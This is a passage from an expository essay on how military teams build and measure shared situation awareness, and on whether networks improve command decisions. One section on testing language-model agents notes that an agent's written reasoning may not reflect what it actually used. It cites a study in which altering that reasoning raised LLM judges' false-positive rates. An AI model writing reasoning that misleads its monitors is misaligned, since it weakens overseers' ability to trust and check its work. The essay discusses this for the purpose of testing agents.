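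Humr and colleagues, who prefer an alternative called situations theory, object that this model separates observers from the physical world and does not explain how two parties could share a cognitive domain. The criticism applies more to the diagram of the three domains than to the definition, because Alberts and colleagues say that every mind is unique and require only that awareness be similar in each.

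### Shared mental models

People are more likely to understand a report the same way if they already have similar ideas about how things work. Researchers call these ideas shared mental models when teammates hold them. For example, the pilot and navigator might both know that the photographer needs the aircraft to fly slowly to get a sharp picture. They bring this general knowledge to every mission, whereas the altitude limit at the next target is part of the current situation.

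In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas present a model of how teams use shared mental models to develop awareness of the present situation as a task unfolds, and they derive possible training methods from it. Team members share a way of interpreting events and predicting each other's actions, which they can acquire long before a mission begins.

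The main advantage of shared awareness is that people can anticipate one another without talking. Nofi gives the example of the Prussian General Staff, which tried to train officers so thoroughly that any two of them would reach the same solution from the same information. On the train to East Prussia in 1914, Erich Ludendorff planned to attack two Russian armies in turn. When he reached headquarters, Colonel Max Hoffmann had already prepared an almost identical plan.

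Nofi concedes that nobody can say how often the training worked as well as it did in this anecdote, and notes that the German General Staff, despite its reputation, had not won a war since 1871. The training also took a lot of resources, and during the Second World War the German army had only about 1,500 general staff officers for an average of five million troops.

Nofi follows the organisational researchers Klimoski and Mohammed, who argued in 1994 that a team can hold several mental models at once. The models only have to overlap enough for the team to do its work. Some difference may help, because officers who learned to reason in the same way may make the same mistake. Shared mental models also cannot replace current information. Our navigator and pilot may both understand why an altitude limit matters and still have the wrong figure for it.

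### Distributed situation awareness

*Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) treats the whole system of people and equipment as the unit of analysis. In its example of a fire, a handheld gas analyser detects that fumes have passed a dangerous level. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter, realises that he is at risk and pauses in a doorway. His commander sees him pause and orders the crew back to their vehicles. The commander never sees the reading, and the firefighter doesn't have to explain it. Their different views of the same danger are together enough to get the crew out.

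Stanton and colleagues define distributed situation awareness as the knowledge that is active in a system for a specific task. Team members do not need the same knowledge, because they have different purposes, but their knowledge must be compatible. They also benefit from knowing who knows what, so they can ask the right person. Stanton and colleagues also attribute awareness to a gas analyser, meaning at least that it holds relevant information.

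To apply the idea to command and control, they observed exercises in a simulated frigate operations room at HMS Dryad, a Royal Navy training establishment. An observer sat behind an officer and listened to his radio traffic. They also interviewed an expert about decisions made during the exercises and extracted 64 "knowledge objects", such as threat, radar and range. Twelve of these were linked to at least five others. Five of the twelve were active while the team identified targets, and ten were active while it engaged them. Most of the information shared among the crew passed through two people, the principal warfare officer and the officer in charge of air defence.

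The study shows how the need for information changes during a mission, but it is weaker evidence about awareness itself. Stanton and colleagues describe their network as the ideal collection of knowledge for the mission. It does not record what each sailor knew at a given moment, or whether that knowledge was correct. They also found that the crew used many of the same knowledge objects against aircraft, ships and submarines, and concluded that sharing these objects would be essential when the threats occurred at the same time.

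The case for looking at the whole system is strongest when a problem starts in the equipment. *State-of-Science*, a review of research on situation awareness by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, discusses the crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the probes that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not know why it had disconnected, what to do with the controls, or that the aircraft had stalled. An investigator who examined only the pilots' thinking would miss that the problem started with the blocked probes.

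Gao and colleagues think that the distributed account also suits teams that include artificial intelligence, partly because it requires awareness to be compatible rather than identical. But "compatible" needs a clearer test. Two people's views might count as compatible if both can be true and the actions that follow from them do not conflict. By this test, the intelligence officer who sees a supply column and the engineer who sees a heavy load on an old bridge have compatible views, but the navigator who thinks the figure is 3,000 feet and the pilot who thinks it is 2,000 do not.

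*State-of-Science* criticises Endsley's approach for equating shared awareness with identical awareness, but she requires identical awareness only where members' information needs overlap. The dispute is therefore smaller than it may seem, since both sides accept that a navigator and a photographer should know different things. They disagree about whether a device can have awareness and whether we can understand a team by examining its members one at a time.

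### Interactive team cognition

If the pilot is wrong about the altitude but the navigator has the right figure, the system still contains it. This will not save the aircraft unless the navigator tells the pilot in time. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) hold in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* that such interaction, meaning a team's communication and coordination, is the team's cognition.

Cooke and colleagues study crews flying a simulated unmanned aircraft, with the same three roles as the invented crew. Good coordination follows a fixed order at each target. The navigator sends the pilot information about the target, the pilot and photographer negotiate an altitude and airspeed, and the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good. The researchers regard the team as aware of a change if the members who are needed to respond notice it and correct for it in time. They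 sometimes test this by introducing a roadblock, an unexpected event the crew must handle.

They argue that a team that coordinates badly will probably fail even if its members have all the right knowledge between them. The twelve-fact example leaves out this problem because it counts what people know at one moment. By the end of the mission, every fact may have reached everyone who needs it, but the altitude limit is useless to a pilot who receives it a minute after passing the target. Messages are also easier to study, because researchers can record them as they happen but can only infer what people are thinking.

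Cooke and colleagues report that interaction mattered more than shared knowledge in their laboratory's earlier experiments. Even if this is right, it does not follow that interaction *is* the team's cognition. Coordination might predict success better than knowledge does and still depend on knowledge. A crew could exchange messages in the right order and at the right time, yet every message could contain the wrong altitude. Equating interaction with cognition also makes it hard to explain how Ludendorff and Hoffmann reached the same plan before discussing it.

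### Should everyone have the same display?

The differences matter when someone decides what to put on the crew's screens. If all three members see all twelve facts, they have 36 items to look at between them, half of which they don't need for their own roles. The role-tailored displays that the National Academies committee recommends fit Endsley's account and would normally show each person only the six facts relevant to their role.

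The best argument for a common display is that it gives the crew more chances to catch a mistake. The photographer does not need the altitude limit for her own work, but if she sees 3,000 on her screen and hears the pilot say 2,000, she can speak up. This works only if she is paying attention and the display is right. Two independent sources would guard better against a wrong entry. The navigator could read the limit from a chart, the pilot could read it from the written order, and they could compare the two.

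Stanton and colleagues warn that trying to share every view among everyone might confuse or mislead people. They would put more effort into making sure the pilot knows whom to ask about the limit. A trainer who believed in shared mental models might leave the screens unchanged and have the crew practise together until the navigator could tell when the pilot would need the figure. Cooke and colleagues would check whether the navigator sends it in time, and would train the crew with disruptions that force its members to adapt.

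*State-of-Science* sensibly recommends choosing an account to suit the problem, though some of its authors developed the distributed account and clearly favour it for complex systems. Endsley's approach fits a routine check in which one pilot works through a list. The distributed and interactive accounts are more useful for a large operations room, where nobody could absorb all the information and much depends on who passes it to whom.

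Communications can also fail halfway through a mission. A pilot who can ask the navigator for the altitude limit has no reason to clutter his own screen with it, and the two may work well together that way. But if an enemy jams their channel, he has only what he already knows and what his own display still shows.

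## How is shared awareness measured?

To find out how much the pilot would still know if an enemy jammed his link to the navigator, a researcher can stop the exercise and question him, question him while he flies, ask him to rate his own awareness, or watch what the crew does when something goes wrong. Most of these methods began as measures of one person's awareness. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon and colleagues noted a lack of techniques designed for command and control.

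### Freezing the simulation

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, researchers stop a simulated mission and question the participants. Beforehand, they interview experienced operators about their goals, the decisions they make and the information behind each decision. They use the answers to write questions at each of Endsley's three levels. They might ask a pilot what the lowest safe altitude over the next target is, whether the aircraft is now below it, and whether the aircraft will reach the target before it has to turn for home.

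The simulator stops at a random moment and the screens go blank. Each team member answers questions alone, and then the mission resumes. The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record of that moment and calculates the percentage correct.

Researchers measure shared awareness by asking the same questions of two people who both need the answers. They have to count matching right answers separately from matching wrong ones, since a crew can agree on something false. *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner et al., 2009) presents a procedure for scoring pairs of team members in a military rescue exercise and suggests that many existing methods may inflate awareness scores.

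Two people can agree just by guessing. If they guess independently among four options, they will agree on about a quarter of the questions. A standard correction subtracts this chance agreement from both the score and the maximum. If the pilot and navigator agree on 9 out of 12 questions, their corrected agreement is (0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.67, down from 0.75. With yes-or-no questions, it would be 0.50.

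Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, review the options for military equipment trials and regard questions about facts as the most direct and objective. But freezing the exercise to ask them interrupts the task, and a crew that has answered a question about altitude may then watch its altitude more carefully. A field exercise is also hard to pause, and there may be no exact record of where everything was. Green and colleagues suggest adding a short test to the main trial, either in a simulator or as a controlled excursion of less than a day.

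A pilot who relies on his display for the altitude limit instead of memorising it scores worse when the screens go blank, though on the distributed account of awareness he may be doing his job well. The freeze can also show that the navigator knows the limit, but not whether she would have passed it on in time.

### Questions during the task

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. A signal alerts the pilot that a question is waiting, and he accepts it when his workload allows. The researcher measures how long the pilot takes to answer correctly. A pilot who knows the altitude limit, or knows exactly where to find it, will answer faster than one who has to search for it.

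SPAM avoids the blank screen but still gives the pilot an extra task. He will also put off questions when he is busiest, so the method can miss the moments when he is most likely to lose track of something. In a crew, the questions have to reach one member without the others overhearing. According to the meta-analyses that Green and colleagues cite, SAGAT and SPAM are both reliable and predict performance about equally well. A researcher might choose between them on practical grounds, such as whether she wants to know what people remember or what they can find.

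### Self-ratings and observers

Questionnaires are much easier to use. The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate their understanding, the demand on their attention, and the supply of attention they had available. The usual score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply. If the pilot rates his understanding at 15, demand at 12 and supply at 10, he scores 13. If the next mission is harder and he rates demand at 18, with the other ratings unchanged, he scores 7. Critics therefore complain that SART largely measures workload.

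A self-rating may also reflect confidence more than knowledge. The pilot who believes that the limit is 2,000 feet will rate his understanding highly because he does not know he is wrong. Green and colleagues report one meta-analysis in which SART did not predict scores on objective questions, and another in which it predicted mission performance only weakly. The Mission Awareness Rating Scale, which the U.S. infantry used to rate awareness at each of Endsley's levels, did not predict overall performance. Self-ratings are still useful alongside factual questions, because together they can show which members are confident but wrong.

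An experienced observer can do the rating instead. One published scale lists visible actions that a platoon leader in urban combat should take, and there is some evidence that its scores correlate with answers to factual questions. However, the observer has to infer awareness from behaviour, and a quiet navigator who has understood everything may look much like one who has not. Green and colleagues report that most measurement of awareness in American operational testing nevertheless relies on surveys, and they warn against this when awareness is a critical part of the equipment's purpose.

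### Comparing mental models

These methods mostly measure awareness of the current situation. Mental models are the more general knowledge that people bring to a mission. To compare them, a researcher can ask each team member to rate how closely pairs of concepts, such as airspeed and picture sharpness, are related, and then correlate the ratings. The researcher can also ask members to explain how the system works or predict what a teammate or machine will do. For example, the pilot and navigator each write down whether they think the photographer will ask for a lower airspeed if the wind rises, and the photographer writes down what she would do.

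A prediction is usually easier to score than an explanation, because the researcher can check whether it came true. Similar ratings show that two people think alike, but both may be wrong or unable to use their knowledge under pressure. The National Academies committee considers shared mental models quite difficult to measure objectively, and thinks that research on situation awareness offers better-developed measures.

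*Battle Command Teams' Workload* found little agreement between the models held by members of army command teams. It recommends smaller, more structured experiments with a well-trained team whose members stay together. If the members don't know each other, low agreement might have nothing to do with the command tools.

### Roadblocks and CAST

When hundreds of people each see a different part of the battlefield, it is unclear what it means for the team to notice a critical change. In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, Gorman, Cooke and Winner address this problem with Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), which tests whether the right members notice a roadblock and deal with it together.

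Suppose headquarters raises the altitude limit over the next target from 3,000 to 3,500 feet and tells only the navigator. The camera works at either height, so the photographer doesn't need to do anything. The researcher records who sees the change directly and when, who learns of it from someone else, who acts, and whether the aircraft climbs before it reaches the target. She then compares the people involved with those who were needed. Cooke and colleagues specify that only the members who are absolutely necessary should make the correction. If the navigator's warning makes the photographer stop work to check her camera, the crew has coordinated less well than if the pilot had simply climbed.

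In a simpler version, the researcher records 1 if the crew overcomes the roadblock and 0 if it doesn't. This loses a lot of information, including whether the crew noticed the roadblock. A pilot might climb to avoid a cloud and overcome a roadblock he never noticed, while another crew might notice it at once but have an aircraft that climbs too slowly. The full record would distinguish these cases. However, it still covers only the events the experimenters choose to introduce, and crews may start looking out for them after the first few.

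Roadblock scores also come close to measuring performance. If a crew has to overcome a roadblock to photograph a target, and its performance score counts photographs, overcoming more roadblocks tends to raise that score automatically. A correlation between the two scores is then weak evidence that awareness improves performance. Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving the affected targets out of the performance score, or by testing whether roadblock scores from one mission predict performance on the next. They cannot remove it entirely, because overcoming a roadblock takes flying skill as well as awareness.

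### Communication patterns

Crews' messages leave a record, so researchers can study coordination without interrupting it. They can count how often members push information (send it before anyone asks) or pull it (ask for it), and check whether it arrives in time. Text messages make this easier because each one has a time stamp, but the stamp shows when someone sent the message, not when the recipient read it.

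Green and colleagues propose measuring awareness with reports that military units already make. Commanders list the "essential elements of information" they most need, and testers can measure how many of these a unit reports, how many reports are correct, and how long they take. A sensor operator who reports 40 of 50 known elements, 36 of them correctly, has reported 80% of the elements with 90% accuracy. Nobody has validated this as a measure of awareness, and a correct report does not show that the commander understood it.

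Other measures ignore what the messages say and look only at their flow. Recurrence analysis finds out how often a pattern repeats itself. Take two crews that each send eight messages, with N for the navigator, P for the pilot and F for the photographer:

- Crew A: N P F N P F N P
- Crew B: N P F N P N F P

Messages 1 to 8 run along two sides of a square grid. A dot, called a recurrent point, marks each cell where the row and column messages come from the same sender. The plot leaves out the main diagonal, where every message matches itself, and one of the two halves, which mirror each other. If a stretch of the sequence repeats, its dots form a diagonal line of message pairs that are all the same distance apart.

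| Distance between messages | Matching pairs in crew A | Matching pairs in crew B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 4–6 |
| 3 | 1–4, 2–5, 3–6, 4–7, 5–8 (a line of five) | 1–4, 2–5 (a line of two); 5–8 |
| 4 | None | 3–7 |
| 5 | None | 1–6 |
| 6 | 1–7, 2–8 (a line of two) | 2–8 |

Determinism (DET) is the share of recurrent points that lie on diagonal lines of at least a chosen minimum length. If P(*l*) is the number of lines of length *l*, with isolated points counted as lines of length 1, then:

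DET = [sum of *l* × P(*l*) for all *l* at or above the minimum] ÷ [sum of *l* × P(*l*) for all *l*]

If a line must have at least two points, crew A scores (5 + 2) / 7, or 100%. Crew B also has seven recurrent points, but only two of them form a line, so it scores 2/7, or 29%. The navigator, pilot and photographer send the same number of messages in both crews, and only the order differs.

Researchers cannot judge a crew by determinism alone; they also need to know what the messages said and what was happening at the time. By this measure crew A looks better, since it keeps to the fixed order that Cooke and colleagues recommend at each target. But suppose the altitude limit changes after the fifth message. Crew B's navigator immediately interrupts with the new figure, while crew A carries on in its usual order and nobody mentions the change. Crew A's value is then higher because it was too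 rigid to make the useful adaptation that crew B made. On a quiet mission, the same sixth message from crew B's navigator might have been a correction of her own mistake, and crew B's determinism would have been the same.

The value also depends on her choices. If she requires lines of at least three points, crew A falls to 5/7, or 71%, and crew B to zero. In some experiments with drone crews, researchers instead record whether each member sent anything in each minute, then look for moments when all three members' patterns recur together. If the analysis counts silence as a match, a crew that never communicates scores 100%.

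### Physiological measures

Another way to avoid interrupting people is to measure their physiological signals. Eye trackers show where someone looks and for how long, electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and other sensors measure heart rate and skin conductance. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that uses these signals to estimate awareness.

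One comprehensive review screened 1,178 records and kept 25 studies. Eye movements were the most reliably associated with other measures of awareness, EEG was promising but had little evidence behind it, and heart and skin measures gave mixed results. Heart and skin measures respond to workload and stress, so a racing heart might mean that the pilot has spotted a problem or is only nervous. Some studies had fewer than 20 participants, and only a minority compared the signals with a validated measure of awareness. Some of the eye-tracking evidence is less reassuring because it relies on agreement with SART, which has its own weaknesses.

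Sekkati and colleagues hope that machine learning can combine several signals into a continuous estimate, including by training on large amounts of unlabelled data. Someone still has to check the estimate against what people know. The researchers warn that a false alarm could lead software to intervene needlessly and that a missed lapse could leave an operator without help. They recommend treating the estimates as uncertain.

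Their review focuses on individual operators and leaves models of team awareness to future work. Two officers who look at the same symbol for the same length of time may still disagree about whether the trucks it represents carry troops or refugees. Some researchers look for synchrony between teammates' brain signals, but the National Academies committee notes that it is hard to say what the equivalent sensor for a machine would be. The committee considers sensor-like data from the machine more promising than surveys.

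### Questioning a machine member

If the crew's navigator is a conventional program, a tester can look up the altitude limit in its database. This shows that the program stores the limit, but not that it uses the limit when it plans a route. To check that, the tester can change the limit from 3,000 to 4,000 feet and see whether the planned route rises.

An agent built on a language model can answer the pilot's questions in words, so SAGAT seems easy to apply to it. The tester pauses the agent, disconnects its databases and other tools as she would blank a person's screen, and asks for the altitude limit. She could also save a copy of the agent's state and question the copy while the original continues undisturbed, which isn't possible with a human crew member.

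The answer is harder to interpret, though. The model generates it in response to the question, so different wording may produce a different answer. The agent might state the limit correctly and still plan a route below it. If its tools are connected, it might look up a figure only because it was asked. The tester therefore needs to change the input and watch the route here too.

The National Academies committee expects machine teammates to need models of the task, their human teammates and their own performance. A tester could ask questions about each of these. For example, she could ask the agent what altitude limit the pilot is using, ask the pilot what limit the agent is using, and compare each answer with the limit the other is actually using.

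Logs can show which sources the agent queried, what they returned, what the agent stored and which messages it sent. A record that a database returned 2,000 feet at 14:02 may reveal the origin of a mistake that the human crew could not explain. Logs cannot show whether the pilot understood a message, and an entry in the agent's memory does not prove that the figure affected the route.

Many agents also produce written reasoning, but it may not be a reliable record of what they "knew". Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models judged other agents' work. Changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, increased the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting cases than to certifying a system.

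### Testing agentic AI in command and control

Richard and colleagues (2026) list shared awareness as one of eight criteria for effective command and control, along with information quality, situational awareness, understanding, decision quality, decision timeliness, synchronization, and calibrated trust and oversight. They describe it as "Consistency across rotations, echelons, and partners", meaning from one shift to the next, between levels of command, and among allies. Testers could use this description to decide what to compare, but it includes no scale or passing score. They would also have to score the accuracy of the picture, which consistency doesn't measure.

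One study covers 240 documented testing practices and interviews with a dozen experts, but leaves the assessment of human supervision to later research because it requires experiments with people. A test of shared awareness would have to include such experiments, since an agent's log does not record what the officers think.

In one scenario, software maintains a picture of the sea for a group of ships while officers change shifts. It passes on sensor observations and its own inferences without marking which is which. The outgoing and incoming officers might agree that a contact is hostile, but both wrongly believe that a sensor identified it as hostile when the software only inferred this. A test would have to record the source of every item in the picture and question both officers around the time of the handover, including about which items the sensors observed.

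In another scenario, software agents at different levels of command exchange summaries in ordinary language. If "the bridge may be weak" becomes "the bridge is weak" two levels up, the commanders will hold different views even though every message arrived. The tester needs the text of each summary, the sources each agent consulted, and the commanders' answers to the same questions.

Testers need to repeat runs because the same software can give two staffs different plans for the same problem. If the staffs disagree, the cause could be the software or the people. A tester could give some pairs of staffs identical output from one recorded run, and give the two staffs in other pairs output from different runs. Any extra disagreement in the second group would point to the software. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects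 smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so one successful demonstration would be weak evidence. Each run should also start from the same saved memory, because an agent that has accumulated a week of experience is no longer quite the same system.

The test would also need a record of which recommendations officers reject and why. Approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when officers stop checking its recommendations, so a high rate does not show that they understand them. The sensor data, agents' logs and officers' answers also need timestamps from the same clock. Otherwise, two officers might seem to disagree about a ship's position when one answered a minute later than the other.

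## Does shared awareness improve command decisions?

In the 1990s, American defence analysts developed a theory of war on the assumption that it does. Network-centric warfare is the idea that a force fights better when a network links its people, sensors and weapons. Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues examined the idea for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). They set out its central claim as a chain:

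1. A well-networked force shares information better.
2. Sharing information improves its quality and improves shared awareness.
3. Shared awareness lets units coordinate without waiting for orders, which the theory calls self-synchronisation, and makes command faster.
4. Self-synchronisation and faster command make missions far more successful.

Any step between sharing a report and winning a battle can fail. Suppose the drone operator reports the trucks over a new network. The infantry commander might be too busy to open the report, or he might read it and think the trucks are carrying refugees. He might understand it perfectly but have no authority to move his troops. Or he might move them at once and lose anyway because he is outnumbered. We therefore can't infer much about whether members of a networked force shared awareness just from whether the force won or lost.

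### Link 16 in air combat

The most impressive numbers come from a U.S. Air Force comparison, made in the mid-1990s at the request of Congress, between F-15 fighters that had only voice radio and F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link. Pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties. In both groups, an AWACS radar aircraft directed the F-15s against opponents who had only voice radio. The fights ranged from two F-15s against two opponents to eight against sixteen.

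With voice radio alone, the F-15s "destroyed" 3.10 opponents for each aircraft they lost by day and 3.62 at night. With Link 16, they "destroyed" 8.11 by day and 9.40 at night. Both ratios rose by a factor of about 2.6.

Gonzales and colleagues tried to work out why. Only one person can speak at a time on a voice channel, so AWACS and the pilots could describe about three aircraft every ten seconds. Listeners had to picture the aircraft's positions and speeds while the next report was coming in. Link 16 has 128 time slots per second, each long enough to describe one aircraft, and a screen in every cockpit shows the reported aircraft. A pilot can therefore see an opponent that only AWACS or another fighter has detected.

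They then modelled one engagement between four F-15s and four opponents and scored the steps in the chain from 0 to 1. For location, a pilot gets 1 point for each aircraft whose position he received within the last second, 0.25 for each whose report is between one and ten seconds old, and nothing for the rest. His score is the total divided by nine, the number of aircraft including the AWACS. A pilot with fresh reports on four aircraft and slightly older reports on two would score (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 9 = 0.5.

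| Step | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from own sensors | 0.28 | 0.28 | Model |
| Information available to each pilot | 0.40 | 0.91 | Model |
| Information shared across the force | 0.15 | 1.00 | Model |
| Each pilot's awareness | 0.45 | 0.91 | Model |
| Each pilot's decisions | 0.20 | 1.00 | Pilot interviews and model |
| Mission effectiveness | 0.38 | 1.00 | Kill ratios in the sorties |

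The study calculated the pilots' awareness with a model instead of measuring it. For pilots with Link 16, the awareness score is the same as the information score, because the model assumes that pilots take in everything on their screens. A pilot who misread his screen, or never looked at it, would still have scored 0.91. For pilots with voice radio, the model also allows for memory by giving a report between one and ten seconds old a 50% chance of remaining valid for another ten seconds. The study scored shared information but did not score shared awareness.

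There is even less evidence about decisions. Gonzales and colleagues formally interviewed two pilots who had used Link 16, one of them a key participant in the trials, and discussed their findings with four others. The pilots described four tactics that the data link had improved. The researchers then worked out whether each group would have known enough to use these tactics well. They acknowledge that they had no data on what the pilots actually decided, but still conclude that the case validates the overall conclusions of the network-centric claim, which seems too strong to me. The sorties are good evidence that Link 16 helped pilots win simulated air battles, but the explanation of how it did so is a plausible reconstruction.

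Link 16 also changed several things at once. It gave each pilot a more accurate picture, made the pilots' pictures more alike, and took most of the position reports off the radio, so pilots could use the voice channel to discuss what to do. The model leaves out the quality of these discussions for lack of data. Cooke and colleagues hold that communication and coordination are a team's cognition, so they could reasonably cite the result as support for their view. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving some pilots the display while keeping their radio full of position reports, and giving others a radio free of those reports but no display.

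### How sharing can improve decisions

Two of the four tactics don't need shared awareness in the strict sense. In one, pilots fought more engagements before they ran low on fuel, because they could quickly see the most efficient line of attack. In the other, they turned towards opponents earlier, sometimes before either side's fighter radar had detected the other. Both tactics require good information from other pilots' sensors, but the other pilots don't have to understand the situation in the same way.

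The other two tactics depend more on what the pilots know about each other. Normally a wingman guards against surprise attacks while the flight leader fights. With Link 16, the leader could let him attack too, since both could see where the threats were. In an ambush, one F-15 chases an opponent towards other F-15s that have switched off their radars or are hiding in a canyon. The chasing pilot has to know where they are, and their pilots have to recognise what he is doing. Gonzales and colleagues give this as an example of self-synchronisation.

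On the ground, shared awareness could help in much the same ways, such as by reducing conflicting actions. *A Concept for Command and Control* (Leonhard, Buchanan and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Coast Guard and the Louisiana National Guard ran separate rescue efforts in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Two boat crews who don't know each other's assignments may search the same street while nobody searches the next one. With a shared list of the streets already searched, they could avoid this without an order from above.

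People who understand a colleague's situation can also help without being asked. A supply officer who sees that an artillery battery is firing much more than planned can send shells before it runs out. Colleagues can catch each other's mistakes too. A navigator who knows the altitude limit can correct a pilot who announces the wrong one.

Shared awareness may matter most when an order no longer fits the situation. Suppose an infantry commander has orders to cross a bridge and block the road beyond it, but the bridge collapses. Knowing only his own orders, he may spend the afternoon looking for another way across. But if he knows that another company has already crossed at a ford and can block the road, he can hold the near bank and cover it with fire. A U.S. Army experiment in C3Conflict, a simulated battlefield, offers some support for this. Researchers studying which members of a small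 unit should carry the Army's Nett Warrior equipment concluded that fully equipping team leaders promoted their autonomy and their awareness of the battlefield. They also thought these leaders would probably be better prepared to take over command.

### Evidence from ground forces

Ground forces have found it harder to turn a network into shared awareness. The U.S. Army's first Stryker brigade, an infantry unit in armoured vehicles, went to Iraq with a full set of digital command systems. According to Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005), a leaked Army report found problems with speed, overheating, maintenance and compatibility with other systems. A study that counted this brigade as "networked" might underestimate what a working network could do.

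RAND (2007) compared the brigade with a second Stryker brigade and with the 101st Airborne Division, which had only limited digital communications. All three had operated in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. The comparison bears directly on whether the network gave the Stryker brigades an information advantage and made them more effective. But while the Air Force had assigned similar F-15 units different equipment under similar conditions, the units in Iraq differed in more than their communications, and the war changed over those two years, so a difference in results could have had several causes.

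A network can also give commanders a clear view of only part of the situation. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, Garstka, a leading advocate of network-centric warfare, estimated that the network improved information by a factor of between 10 and 100 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said that commanders had never before had such a picture on so large a scale. Yet he admitted that they could see their own forces much better than the enemy's, because the two pictures were on different networks. Knowing where friendly units are helps a commander avoid shelling them, but it doesn't show him where the enemy is.

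At least one American test timed how long people took to build shared awareness. An aircrew and a ground controller, who directs air strikes near friendly troops, worked through a scenario set in Baghdad. With a faster network that let them send current images to and from the cockpit, they built shared awareness an average of 7 minutes and 10 seconds sooner than with Link 16, and the missions took less time. This is more direct evidence than the F-15 kill ratios are that a better network can help people understand a situation together, but shorter missions don't necessarily mean better decisions.

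From 2004 to 2007, DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency, ran experiments that addressed the gap between information and awareness more directly. Alexander Kott later edited a book about them, *Battle of Cognition*. According to *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015), a prototype command system merged all the available data into a shared picture for a lightly armoured force. During each simulated battle, instruments and human observers tracked both the awareness that the available information made possible and the awareness that the soldiers actually showed. The scores combined the location, condition, priority and number of the enemy's forces.

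For example, if sensors have found eight of ten enemy vehicles but the commander shows that he knows about only five, the possible score is 80% and the actual score is 50% on a simple count. Another sensor might raise the possible score to 90% without changing the actual score. The model of the F-15 pilots could not detect this gap because it counted everything on a pilot's screen as something he knew. DARPA's method would at least reveal it, although observers can wrongly conclude that a quiet commander has noticed little.

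### What sharing costs

The more information people share on a network, the more its users have to read. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan discuss a rule of thumb that a network's usefulness grows with the square of its number of users. By this rule, a network with 200 users is four times as useful as one with 100, but its users cannot read four times as fast. Cummings et al. expect the resulting overload to be worst during short bursts of action, when it would do the most harm.

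Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment in which simulated Tomahawk missiles flew themselves and operators only planned and supervised. The operators' performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the pace was slow or fast. Overload could have reduced both, so the result does not show that worse awareness caused worse performance. They also note that researchers still dispute how closely the two are related.

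Irrelevant information can impair people's work. In a chat room experiment, investigators varied the overall rate of messages but kept constant the rate of messages addressed to the participants. The overall rate affected their work on some tasks, even when the extra messages were irrelevant to them. A headquarters that copies everyone into everything may accomplish less as a result.

Additional sources can also fail to improve understanding. In another experiment, participants reported on a battlefield and placed the symbols for friendly and enemy units on a map. They understood the battlefield no better with six sources of information than with two when the total amount of information was the same. Surprisingly, they found the two-source workstation more demanding. The experiment didn't test whether more information would have helped, but it suggests that the number of feeds is a poor measure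 of a command post's quality.

Summarising information for a common display saves attention but removes detail. Cummings and colleagues describe preliminary work on two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One showed detailed information about both, and military users generally agreed that it gave them too much work. The other was more graphical and used a search program to narrow the options, but users felt that it left out details they needed to understand the problem fully. An officer who shares only the summary may pass on a conclusion without the facts a colleague would need to question it.

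Discussion also takes time. A six-minute briefing for ten officers uses an hour of staff time, and the situation keeps changing while they meet. Such meetings may still be worthwhile, because a series of controlled warfighting experiments found that the main influences on a team's awareness were having a relatively complete common operational picture and the time its members spent working on that picture together.

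### One error for everyone

Suppose three officers identify the same trucks from separate sources, and each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only one time in a thousand. If they instead rely on a common feed that is wrong one time in fifty, each officer is right more often, but all three are wrong whenever the feed is, which is twenty times as often as with separate sources.

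The separate sources are an advantage only if the officers compare their conclusions. If they never talk, the common feed is better. A sensible compromise is to have the officers assess the evidence separately before sharing their conclusions. This takes longer, so a staff might reserve it for questions that could lead to a strike, such as whether the trucks are carrying troops or refugees.

A shared display can mislead its users if it lacks important information, however many people see it. This happened in the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which Cummings and colleagues use to illustrate overload. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, but the control room had no indication that the valve was open and no instrument that measured the coolant in the core. The operators inferred from another reading that the coolant level was acceptable. Hundreds of alarms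 and warnings followed, and the operators focused on several wrong explanations and ignored some information that didn't fit.

### Speed and understanding

Leonhard and colleagues, a team of former military officers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, criticize network-centric warfare for "the deification of speed at the expense of understanding". They argue that the theory treats command as if it were all about finding targets and hitting them quickly. In counterinsurgency, they say, cultural understanding, relationships, supplies and patience matter far more.

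In one example, an army captain approaches a village in Iraq's Al Anbar province in 2007, after reports of insurgent activity overnight. His equipment links him to his headquarters, his platoons and his supporting artillery, but he needs a translator, a conversation with the local sheikhs, and the goodwill of an influential mullah. He is also worried about some medical interns visiting the village, whom he hasn't heard from for hours. His radio can't reach the people he most needs. A faster link to the artillery wouldn't help him, and might tempt him to use artillery.

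An obvious reply is that delay also causes deaths. Hurricane Katrina, another of Leonhard and colleagues' own examples, supports this. People in flooded houses could not wait for the Coast Guard to learn its way around New Orleans, so rescuers took along police, wildlife officers and fire officials who already knew the city. When voice communications failed, they used text messages and commercial email. They gained understanding with little delay, mostly by finding the right people.

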